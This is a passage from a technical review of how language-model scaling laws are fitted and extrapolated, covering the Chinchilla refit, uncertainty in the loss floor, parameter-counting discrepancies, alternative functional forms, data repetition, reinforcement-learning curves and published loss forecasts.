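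The other fault was that the optimizer, L-BFGS, stopped too soon. It stops when further improvement falls below a preset threshold. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the penalties over the runs instead of adding them up. Averaging does not change which constants are best, but it makes the values the optimizer works with hundreds of times smaller, so the improvement fell below the threshold before the optimizer had found the best constants. One of the lead authors confirmed this after the first version of the replication appeared.

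At the small end the two sets of constants are almost impossible to tell apart. The table compares the losses that they predict at 20 tokens per parameter, with the published constants unrounded:

| Compute (FLOP) | Published constants | Refitted constants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.531 | 2.530 | −0.001 |
| 1.2 × 10²² | 2.106 | 2.131 | 0.025 |
| 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.897 | 1.955 | 0.058 |
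| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.795 | 1.878 | 0.083 |

Under the refitted law, reaching the 1.897 in the third row takes about 21 times as much compute as under the published constants. The best way to divide a budget at Chinchilla's scale also changes, from about 70 tokens per parameter with the published constants to about 20 with the refitted ones. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that their other two approaches supported, so the apparent conflict between Approach 3 and the other approaches came from the unfinished search.

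The early stop also made the result look far more certain than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent $a$. They obtained it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample from the runs (some runs appear more than once, others not at all), refitting the law to each sample and measuring how much the answer varies. Because the optimizer stopped early on every refit, the constants stayed close to their starting values and the answers hardly varied.

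With a working optimizer, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated $a$ at 0.513, with an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times the published width. The width of such an interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so matching the published width would take 2,500 times as many runs as the 240 they fitted. That is 600,000 runs, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had trained a little over 400.

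Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, ruled out the possibility that the wide interval came from reading losses from colors. A figure stored as vector graphics contains the coordinates of every marker as numbers, which software can read far more precisely than a person can trace them. They decoded 115 runs this way from another Chinchilla figure, which shows loss on an ordinary axis, and repeated the bootstrap. Their interval was about 0.045 wide, compared with the reported 0.001, and their central estimate was about 0.50.

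Sun and Xiao also reproduced the narrow interval by starting each refit from the constants that fit the full set of runs, a common shortcut, instead of searching from scratch. In both explanations, the refits stay too close to their starting point.

The Chinchilla paper's main advice, to grow parameters and data in roughly equal proportion, still holds, and the corrected fit supports it better than the published one did. But the corrected fit does not support a precise ratio. For budgets of $10^{26}$ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that their refitted law was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

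### Why small runs barely determine the floor

The refit raised the floor from 1.69 to 1.82, and in the table of predicted losses the gap between the two laws grows towards that difference. Other fitting choices also change the floor. Including the five dropped runs raises it to 1.89 and increases the standard error of $B$ to several times $B$ itself. Those runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, a ratio nobody would choose for a large run, but they still change the estimate of the loss a perfect model could achieve.

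Czech and colleagues fitted 217 of the Chinchilla runs with different error measures. Squared error gave a floor of 1.905, squared error on the logarithm of the loss gave 1.893, and a Huber penalty gave 1.827. Estimates of the floor from the Chinchilla experiment range from 1.69 to 1.91. That spread is about as large as the excess loss in the worked example at $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

Small runs end far above the loss floor, so its value has to be extrapolated. A smaller exponent can largely compensate for a floor that is too low. Suppose the true law has a floor of 1.69, an exponent of 0.154 and a loss 0.89 above the floor at $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. Another law with a floor of 1.50 and an exponent of 0.127 can stay within 0.009 of it over the range of the nine Chinchilla budgets, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP.

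Real losses scatter around a fitted curve by roughly 0.01 to 0.05, judging by the noise levels that Czech and colleagues matched to published experiments. A misfit of 0.009 can't be detected within that scatter unless there are many runs to average over. But at 300 times the largest budget, the true law gives a loss of 1.915 and the rival gives 1.850. Under the true law, reaching 1.850 would take about nine times the planned compute.

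More runs at the same budgets reduce the scatter. A wider range of budgets makes the two laws easier to tell apart, but it is expensive. If the developer raised the largest budget a hundredfold, the misfit of the best curve with the rival floor would grow only from 0.009 to about 0.026.

Leaving out the floor is a more extreme version of the same mistake, and it is easiest to miss when the budgets span a narrow range. In the example, the true curve has an exponent of 0.154, but a pure power law with an exponent of 0.062 also stays within about 0.009 of it over budgets from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP.

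Although its exponent is too small, the pure power law predicts too much improvement, because it has no floor and keeps falling where the true curve flattens. At 300 times the largest of these budgets, it predicts a loss of 1.81, while the true loss is 2.06.

### How far apart equally good fits can be

A confidence interval describes how much the best fit would change if the runs were different. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) asked how much the forecast can change when the runs stay the same and only the constants differ. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect.

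They used four published sets of runs:

| Runs | Number in the fit | Compute range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 123 | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ |
| Llama 3 | 133 | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 1 × 10²² |
| Apple, on the DCLM dataset | 149 | 1 × 10¹⁸ to 4 × 10²² |
| Delphi, an open suite whose developers also forecast larger runs | 81 | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 4 × 10²⁰ |

For each set, they first ran Approach 3 in close to its usual form, from 3,125 starting points, and noted the fitting error. Then, among fits whose error was no higher, they looked for the two that predicted the highest and lowest loss for a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter with 300 times the largest compute in the set.

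By the usual criterion, both extreme fits are at least as good as the one a developer would have reported. Yet their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same target loss differed by a factor of 14 in the set where they were closest and 146 in the set where they were furthest apart.

These factors look large because the exponent is small. On a curve with the Chinchilla exponent, a factor of 14 in compute corresponds to a difference of about 50% in excess loss, and a factor of 146 to slightly more than a doubling. A developer who needs only a rough estimate of loss might accept a 50% difference, but even a factor of 14 in compute is far too large an error for comparing two training methods or estimating when a given loss will be affordable.

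Mlodozeniec and Frei deliberately searched for the two ends of the range, and their method does not indicate how likely the truth is to lie near either one. Most of the acceptable fits may well cluster in the middle. The search was also local, so it might have missed fits that are even further apart. The range does not include the randomness of training either. Each loss comes from a single run, and a repeat with another random seed would shift the whole set of acceptable fits.

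Part of the spread also comes from poor optimization. If the standard search stops well short of the best fit, it sets a lax standard, and many mediocre fits pass. To find out how lax, Mlodozeniec and Frei needed the lowest fitting error that any constants could achieve, which no number of starting points can guarantee. (On the Llama 3 runs, a grid with only 32 starting points happened to find a better fit than the one with 3,125.)

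They used a method called branch and bound. They first rewrote the formula so that raising any of its five constants can only raise the predicted loss of every run. A box of constants sets a range for each of the five. Setting all five to the low ends of their ranges gives the smallest loss that any fit in the box can predict for a given run, and setting them to the high ends gives the largest. If the observed loss falls outside those bounds, every fit in the box misses it by at least the distance to the nearer bound.

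No fit in the box can have a total error below the sum of these unavoidable errors. The program discards the box if that sum is larger than the total error of the best fit found so far. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and repeats the test on each half. Eventually no remaining box can contain a fit that improves on the best one found by more than a chosen tolerance.

By this measure, the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. Near 180%, better optimization would rule out many of the fits that make up the spread, but at 2% it would help little. Denser grids of starting points generally narrowed the range, but they are not guaranteed to.

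Even a nearly perfect search for the best fit can leave the forecast ambiguous. In an artificial example with ten losses and 2% noise, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits that were both provably within 1% of the minimum fitting error. Extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the two fits differed by a factor of 74.6 in compute. Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the example to produce this outcome by making the true curve bend from an exponent of 0.47 to one of 0.33 near the low end of the data, so it does not show how often real training runs are this ambiguous.

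### Remedies and what they cost

Some of the fixes take little effort. Adding up the penalties instead of averaging them, or tightening the stopping threshold, would have prevented the early stop in the Chinchilla fit. Printing exponents to four decimal places would have prevented the rounding error. A bootstrap that runs a new search for every sample takes more computing time than the shortcut, but only a tiny fraction of the time needed to train the models. If developers published their losses in a table, nobody would have to read the values off figures to check them.

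Users of Approach 2 can filter their runs before fitting, as Czech and colleagues did. They removed points far to one side of each valley, then budgets where the curvature was not clearly positive, then any budget left with fewer than six points. This brought the two approaches into close agreement on Llama 3 but left a sizeable gap on the Chinchilla runs. Filtering also discards runs that researchers have already paid for.

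They prefer to drop the parabola and make Approach 3 easier to solve. Once $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have trial values, the formula is linear in $E$, $A$ and $B$, so ordinary least squares finds the best values of those three exactly. The computer then searches over two numbers instead of five. A grid of 1,024 trial points can test 32 values of each number when there are two, but only four values of each when there are five.

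Czech and colleagues tested the method on 9,216 sets of simulated losses with noise and off-center grids. Its worst error in the exponent $a$ was 34%, compared with 44% for the usual form of Approach 3 and 716% for Approach 2. When Approach 3 started from a single random point, its error reached as much as 296%, so its accuracy depends on how well it searches for the best fit. Even with equal exponents and perfectly centered grids, which suit Approach 2 best, its estimates had about eight times the variance of those from the other two methods.

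The shortcut works only with squared error on the loss itself, so it can't be used to fit the logarithm of the loss or to limit the influence of odd runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei say that in their experience, which they call anecdotal, fits to the logarithm extrapolate better. The shortcut also returns only one set of constants, so a developer using it still doesn't see other sets that fit about as well.

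*On the origin of neural scaling laws* recommends describing the runs with a small neural network, trained to predict loss from $N$ and $D$, instead of the five-constant formula. The network estimates losses between the runs, and a developer can use these estimates to find the best model size at each budget. In the paper's tests, the network predicted held-out losses considerably better than the formula. But it has no interpretable constants, and it only interpolates. To extrapolate beyond the data, a developer still has to fit a power law with a floor to the losses at the best sizes, and the floor is as uncertain as before.

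Mlodozeniec and Frei prefer to report the whole range of forecasts from near-optimal fits instead of choosing one. Branch and bound can calculate that range with a guarantee. For a law with three constants, finding each end of the range took under a minute in their artificial example. But the worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the number of constants, and a guaranteed range at a useful tolerance for the five-constant law needed more compute than they had available, so their figures of 14 and 146 come from an ordinary local search. For now, a developer can do the same and treat the result as the minimum width of the range.

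These methods can only use the information in the existing runs, but better runs add more. Lourie and colleagues measured what better runs require at the smallest scales, fitting scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and testing the laws on a model of 268 million. With 4 randomly chosen training configurations per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and only with 256 was it accurate. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of each run cut the squared prediction error on the largest model by 98%, far more than any change in how they counted parameters. The smallest of these models train in under an hour on a single GPU, so 256 runs at that size take at most about 11 days on one GPU.

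## When the slope measured on small runs does not hold for large ones

A developer can measure an exponent precisely on small runs and still have the wrong exponent for large ones. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, the best model size grows with compute $C$ as $C^{0.73}$, so with 10,000 times more compute, the model should be about 830 times larger. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of about 0.50, it should be about 100 times larger. The two model sizes differ by a factor of about 8 ($10^{4 \times 0.23} \approx 8.3$).

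The gap is even wider at Chinchilla's budget, because the two laws also have different coefficients. Kaplan and colleagues' formula, $N_{opt} = 1.3 \times 10^9\,(C/8.64 \times 10^{19})^{0.73}$, gives about 800 billion parameters, compared with Chinchilla's 70 billion.

The problem was not visible in the quality of the fit. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older procedure on two datasets and got exponents of 0.84 and 0.86. (Kaplan and colleagues' exponent was 0.88 before they adjusted it to 0.73.) The fitted lines accounted for at least 99.8% of the variation in the best model size. After corrections, the exponents were 0.50 and 0.52, and the lines fitted about as well.

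### Parameters missing from the count

A language model has a table, called the embedding, that stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left these parameters out of $N$, and so out of compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) argues that this choice, combined with the small size of the models, explains most of the disagreement.

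The simplest case shows why. Suppose that the loss depends on $N + c$ parameters, but the researchers record only $N$ and leave out a fixed number $c$. The parameter term is then $A/(N+c)^{\alpha}$. Its slope against the recorded count, on logarithmic axes, is

$$\frac{d \ln\left[A\,(N+c)^{-\alpha}\right]}{d \ln N} = -\alpha \times \frac{N}{N+c}$$

With $c$ at 50 million and a true exponent of 0.35, the slope changes with model size as follows:

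| Recorded parameters | $N/(N+c)$ | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 50 million | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 500 million | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| 5 billion | 0.99 | 0.35 |

A fit to small models therefore gives too small an $\alpha$. Since the exponent for the best model size is $a = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, underestimating $\alpha$ makes $a$ too large, and a developer who follows the fit will grow models too fast as compute increases. The omission hardly matters at large scale, but by then the developer has already extrapolated from the wrong slope.

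Real embeddings grow with the model, though more slowly than the rest of it. If a model keeps its proportions, its width grows as the cube root of $N$, and the embedding grows in proportion to the width. Pearce and Song therefore wrote the full count as $N + \omega N^{1/3}$ and found that $\omega = 47{,}491$ matched the Chinchilla models. They put this count into the Chinchilla formula and worked out the best model size again. The result is no longer a power law, but at any given size it has a local exponent $g$. With $x = N^{2/3}$,

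$$\frac{1}{g} = 1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{x+\omega/9}{x+\omega/3} + \frac{\alpha+1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{x+\omega/3}{x+\omega}$$

The refitted Chinchilla constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give these values:

| Recorded parameters | Embedding's share of the full count | Local exponent $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 4.5% | 0.54 |
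| 10 billion | 1% | 0.52 |

Kaplan and colleagues used models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, so their fitted line averaged over most of the range in this table. To imitate them, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models of similar sizes and counted only the non-embedding parameters. A straight-line fit gave an exponent of 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the published ones. They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. From the same runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

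### Settings that suit only the larger models

Porian and colleagues looked for the causes experimentally, with over 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They started from Kaplan and colleagues' procedure and corrected it one step at a time, keeping each correction as they went on to the next:

| Correction | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
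| None | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the output layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fit the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size (without decay) | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The output layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It has about as many parameters as the embedding. Kaplan and colleagues left out its compute, so they undercounted compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest.

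Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters would train on only 100 million tokens and finish about 6% of the way through the warm-up. Small models did better if they trained on extra tokens to get past the warm-up, which made the best small model for each budget look smaller than it should. Porian and colleagues instead set each model's warm-up tokens equal to its number of parameters.

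The fixed batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment, caused a similar problem. With about 524,000 tokens per batch, a model trained on 100 million tokens is adjusted fewer than 200 times. Small models needed smaller batches and different values for the learning rate and for an optimizer setting that controls how far back gradients are averaged.

Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the disagreement to learning-rate decay, but correcting for decay changed the exponent by only 0.03. The final configuration reached the Chinchilla exponent with a constant learning rate, so decay isn't necessary to reach it.

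Pearce and Song attribute more of the gap to counting than Porian and colleagues do, partly because the two papers start from different numbers. Adjusting for batch size lowered Kaplan and colleagues' exponent from 0.88 to 0.73. Pearce and Song tried to explain the 0.73, whereas Porian and colleagues started from the unadjusted procedure. When Porian and colleagues used tuned settings but restored the old count and the old warm-up, they got 0.72. The size of each step in their table also depends on the order in which they made the corrections.

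These faults were all worst for small models, and they all made the best small model look too small, so their effects on the recommended model size added up. In the curve of loss against compute, however, they nearly canceled. Poor settings raised the small models' losses, while the undercount made those models seem to use less compute, so the uncorrected curve almost coincided with the fully corrected one. Someone who checked only that curve could have missed the error in the recommended model sizes.

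Checking how well the loss extrapolates would have been more useful. Only the fully tuned runs had losses that followed a power law with a floor and extrapolated well, so Porian and colleagues suggest treating a predictable loss trend as a sign of good tuning. Their corrected law also predicted an optimal model size at Chinchilla's compute budget within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size, after extrapolating by a factor of about 23,000. But Chinchilla's size was itself chosen by extrapolation and nobody has measured the true optimum at that budget, so this result shows only that two laws agree.

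### How much miscounting the Chinchilla result can take

The parameter counts of the models used to fit the Chinchilla law are also uncertain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* recalculated each model's size from its published dimensions with the standard formula, and every reported count differed from the result by 3.6% to 15.2%. Refitting the law with the recalculated counts made almost no difference, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

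The study then distorted the counts to see what would overturn the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the recommended ratio, but the ratio was still the same at every budget. Random errors mostly widened the uncertainty.

Adding a constant to the parameter counts, or subtracting one, distorted the fit much more. As the constant went from minus 40 million to plus 40 million parameters, the fitted $\alpha$ rose from 0.199 to 0.481. If $\beta$ stays at about 0.37, the best number of tokens per parameter falls about 15-fold over a 10,000-fold rise in compute when $\alpha$ is 0.199, and rises about 3.5-fold when $\alpha$ is 0.481. An error that grows or shrinks steadily with model size had a similar effect.

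The study concludes that the Chinchilla advice holds despite sizable errors, which is fair for the discrepancies it found in the published parameter counts. The most extreme subtraction removes about 95% of the smallest model's 42 million parameters. But leaving out the embeddings of a model that small also removes a large share of its parameters, so small-scale studies need to state exactly which parameters they count.

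### Bends that residuals reveal and bends that they miss

Even with correct counts and good settings, the true curve may not be a single power law. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. For loss against compute with one break, it can be written as

$$L(C) = E + k\,C^{-\gamma_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{C}{C_b}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-(\gamma_1-\gamma_0)f}$$

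The exponent of the excess loss is $\gamma_0$ well below $C_b$, where the bracket is close to 1, and $\gamma_1$ well above it. The constant $f$ sets how gradually the exponent changes. Each further break multiplies the formula by another bracket and adds three more constants.

Whether a developer can detect a break depends mainly on where it is. The evidence is in the residuals, the differences between the observed losses and the fitted curve. Suppose the exponent falls from 0.154 to 0.120 halfway, on a logarithmic scale, through the range of the nine Chinchilla budgets. A single power law with the correct floor can then match the excess loss to within about 2.6%, or 0.01 to 0.04 in loss. Individual runs scatter by about that much, but the residuals would have a pattern, with observed losses above the curve at both ends and below it in the middle. Several runs at each budget could reveal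 it. But a floor that is set too low produces the same pattern, so if the floor is fitted too, the fit will tend to raise it and hide the break.

If the same break is instead at 30 times the largest small run, with $f = 1$, it raises the excess loss at the largest small run by only 0.1%, or about 0.0006 in loss. No analysis of residuals would detect that. At 300 times the largest small run, the excess loss is 8.5% higher than predicted, equivalent to a factor of 1.7 in compute.

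Scaling curves also bend at the small end. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that many curves start nearly flat, close to the performance of an untrained model, and only later follow a power law. A simple power law has no inflection point, so it can't represent this shape. Developers can look for such a bend by dropping the smallest runs and checking whether the fitted exponent changes.

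With enough breaks, the formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so a close fit to the data is weak evidence for it. Caballero and colleagues therefore tested its extrapolations and reported that they were accurate.

A later comparison, *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026), was less favorable. It fitted several laws to five published sets of language-model runs, holding out roughly the tenth of each set that used the most compute. A law with two breaks had a larger typical error than the additive Chinchilla formula on all five sets, though the difference was small on one. On the Chinchilla runs, the error was 6.7% for the law with two breaks and 2.3% for the Chinchilla formula.

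Bryant and Liu gave the broken law a single combined measure of scale instead of separate values for $N$ and $D$. Another single-input law, with no breaks, did about as badly, so the missing second input, rather than the breaks, probably explains most of the gap.

### When parameters and data interact

The additive formula assumes that adding parameters reduces the loss by the same amount however much data the model sees. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this on Farseer, a public collection of 404 runs with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. They found that increasing parameters and data together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Consistent with this, the additive law's residuals were small in the middle of the grid and grew towards the corners, where models had far too much or too little data for their size. The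 residuals were positive in some corners and negative in others.

Their law adds one constant, $k$, which here is an exponent:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

If $k$ is 1, this is the additive formula. On Farseer the fitted $k$ was about 0.4.

To test extrapolation, Videau and colleagues sorted runs into 14 groups by tokens per parameter, held out the eight most expensive in each group, and fitted the laws to the rest. Over the 112 held-out runs, the coupled law had an average error of 0.60%, compared with 2.34% for the additive law, a reduction of 3.9 times. They also fitted a separate power law in compute to each group:

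| Tokens per parameter | Additive law | Coupled law | Separate power law for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 to 7 | 1.52% | 0.45% | 1.32% |
| 10 to 40 | 3.47% | 0.88% | 0.77% |
| 56 to 158 | 1.94% | 0.42% | 0.86% |
| All | 2.34% | 0.60% | 0.99% |

These are percentages of the total loss. In the worked example at $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, an error of 2.34% is equivalent to a factor of about 2 in compute, and an error of 0.60% is equivalent to a factor of about 1.2.

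The additive law did worst between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, a range that includes the commonly used ratio of 20. In that range, the separate power laws did slightly better than the coupled one. A developer who plans to keep the ratio fixed can therefore fit a curve in compute alone, without modeling how $N$ and $D$ interact, but can't use that curve to choose the ratio.

Results for larger extrapolations were mixed. On seven Farseer runs well beyond the fitted range in both size and data, the coupled law's error was 2.31% and the additive law's was 2.46%. On the group's own set of runs, the coupled law reduced the error much more, from 5.17% to 0.70%, but that test had only three large runs. On the original Chinchilla measurements, $k$ was closer to 1 and the two laws were about equally accurate.

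The floor is also harder to interpret. In the Farseer fit, it fell from 0.45 under the additive law to 0.03 under the coupled one. Videau and colleagues don't conclude that the loss could fall almost to zero. A smaller $k$ makes the curve flatten more gradually, which can account for flattening otherwise attributed to the floor, and none of the runs were large enough to separate the two effects.

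The choice of law affects how to split a compute budget between parameters and tokens more than it affects the predicted loss. One order of magnitude beyond the Farseer data, the two laws give optimal token-to-parameter ratios that differ by a factor of about 10. As compute grows, the coupled law gives fewer tokens per parameter on the Farseer data but more on the group's own runs, so the direction of the trend depends on the data and the training recipe.

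A confidence interval doesn't cover this kind of error, because it assumes that the formula has the right shape. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted laws to runs that all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, then used them to predict runs at other ratios. The uncertainty calculated from the fit was about 0.05 for both formulas tested, but the typical error was 0.37 for the Kaplan formula and 0.24 for the Chinchilla formula. The paper attributes the Kaplan formula's error to bias, some of it from searches that never moved from their starting values. Even small runs at a few other ratios can reveal this kind of error before the large run.

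### Repeated text and overfitting

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every training token is new. Once developers run out of new text, they have to train the model on the same text again, and each full pass is called an epoch. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* gives tokens less value each time they are repeated, at a rate set by one constant that works roughly like a half-life.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that this constant changes with the amount of training, which makes it a hidden constant. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared each one with models of the same size that had read only fresh text. Tokens in a second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh token. The number of epochs at which repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones was about

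$$R_c \approx 2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}$$

where $D$ includes the repeats. That is between five and six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, and between ten and eleven at 300.

They also measured how much higher the loss is than it would be with the same amount of fresh text. With $U$ unique tokens and $R$ epochs, the cost was

$$\Delta L = 0.0203\,z^{1.07}, \quad z = \frac{(R-1)N}{U}$$

in bits per byte, a measure of loss that doesn't depend on how the text is cut into tokens. (Here $N$ includes the embeddings.)

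If the unique text is fixed, extra compute is best used to increase model size and epochs together, each roughly in proportion to the square root of compute. Their product then grows about as fast as compute, and so does the loss added by repetition, while the benefit of scaling keeps shrinking. With 500 million unique tokens, loss under the fitted law is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, which takes about $2.6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. Beyond that point, more compute raises the loss. Doubling the unique text roughly quadruples the compute at which loss starts to rise.

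This bend does not appear in runs that read each token once, because $z$ is zero for them. But a developer knows how much text is available and can produce the bend with little compute by training a small model on repeated data. According to the formula, the penalty is the same for a model with 100 million parameters that reads 500 million unique tokens four times as for one with 100 billion parameters that reads 500 billion unique tokens four times. The larger model is hundreds of times bigger than any that Chai and Xiong used to fit the formula, so this equivalence is more a hypothesis to test than a forecast.

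The loss also depends on when the repeats occur, not just on the counts. In one comparison, reading each part of the dataset several times in a row, instead of spreading the repeats out, raised the loss by as much as 0.46 bits per byte. The formula gives an increase of about 0.01 for the four-epoch example.

Scaling laws that treat repeated text as a smaller amount of fresh text never predict a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text would give. About a quarter of the runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss, so these laws can't represent them. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* similarly reports that its law greatly underestimated the final loss of models trained for 44 epochs, whose loss began to rise partway through training.

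A rising loss on new text is the usual sign of overfitting, which happens when a model fits details of its training text that don't carry over to other text. Bryant and Liu gave overfitting its own term:

$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}, \quad h = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + c\,\frac{N^{\gamma}}{U^{\delta}}$$

The first two terms in $h$ work like the Chinchilla terms. The third grows with model size and shrinks as the amount of unique text grows, so a fixed text collection has a best model size, and larger models do worse even with unlimited compute. $L_0$ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The predicted loss never exceeds $L_0$, whereas in the Chinchilla formula it goes to infinity as the amount of data approaches zero.

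On the held-out runs that used the most compute, this law had lower typical errors than the additive law on all five language-model datasets, by factors of about 1.6 to 4.4. Its largest advantage was on Farseer, where the coupled law also did well. Two laws with different shapes can therefore both beat the additive law on runs from the same collection, and neither result establishes which shape holds at larger scales. Bryant and Liu fitted their law to the lowest loss reached during training, so it describes the loss when a developer stops training before overfitting raises it.

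### Reinforcement learning follows a different curve

Developers spend a growing share of compute on reinforcement learning after pretraining, the initial training on text. In the version used for reasoning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

A pretraining law gives no direct information about reinforcement learning. It predicts the loss on text, whereas reinforcement learning aims to raise the score on problems. Part of the compute goes into generating attempts, so $6ND$ doesn't give the total compute. The score is often a pass rate, which can't exceed 100%, while a growing power law has no upper limit.

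Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used over 400,000 hours of GPU time to look for a curve that does fit. They settled on an S-shaped one. If $P_0$ is the pass rate at the start, then

$$P(C) = P_0 + \frac{P_{max} - P_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^{s}}$$

$P_{max}$ is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, $C_{mid}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and $s$ sets how steep the rise is. In the paper's experiments, this curve gave much more stable fits than a power law.

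For their main test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the measured pass rates followed it closely. A larger model also followed its curve when they extended it from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. These extrapolation ratios are only 2 and about 2.8, compared with about 190 for Chinchilla. They also usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because early progress didn't follow the curve.

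The ceiling depended on the training recipe. Computing the final layer at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Other choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better at small budgets had lower ceilings and fell behind at large budgets.

Other groups use a simpler law, in which the pass rate rises by the same amount with every doubling of compute. Near the middle of the S-curve the two are almost the same. Suppose that the pass rate starts at 0.30, the ceiling is 0.61 and $s$ is 1, and draw the straight line that touches the S-curve at its midpoint:

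| Compute relative to $C_{mid}$ | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 0.507 | 0.509 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the same difficulty in real runs. Each law explained, on average, over 99% of the variation in the data used to fit it. Their predictions were reliable for up to twice the compute in mathematics, but more variable in coding and planning. The flattening that would distinguish the two laws usually appears only late in training, at budgets most groups can't afford, and until then the residuals can't show whether the ceiling is close.

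The curve also applies only to a fixed pretrained model and a fixed set of problems. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that the larger model in Khatri and colleagues' experiments matched the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A forecaster who expects a better pretrained model next year can't reuse this year's values of $P_{max}$ and $C_{mid}$, and the pretraining law doesn't give the new ones.

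## How loss forecasts for large training runs have turned out

Several published forecasts of a large run's loss have been close, even though a developer can misjudge the exponent, the floor and the shape of the curve from small runs. The record is short, and in the best-known case nobody outside the company could see the forecast before the result.

### Two early forecasts

That case is GPT-4, which OpenAI described in a technical report in March 2023. OpenAI's researchers fitted a power law in compute with a floor to models that used no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any of its results. It concerned the loss on OpenAI's own code, which the training data did not include. On the published plot, GPT-4's final loss lies almost exactly on the curve. (The report also forecast a coding score, which takes an extra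 step.)

At an extrapolation ratio of 10,000, an exponent error of 0.01 changes the predicted excess loss by 10%, so a close match between forecast and result means that the exponent barely changed over four orders of magnitude. But outsiders can check very little of this, because OpenAI gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, printed no table of losses, and released the forecast together with the result.

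Researchers disclosed much more about another test, published in 2024. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three datasets, and predicted the validation loss of two large runs from experiments that took 300 times less compute. One run had 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The other had 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, about 640 per parameter. By the $6ND$ rule, the first run took about $5.7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and the second about $7.6 \times 10^{21}$.

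The second prediction was harder because it extended the law in both compute and tokens per parameter. It was also more useful, since many developers train small models far past the compute-optimal point. The researchers again published the forecasts and results together, so a reader can't tell how many versions of the law they tried first.

### The Delphi suite

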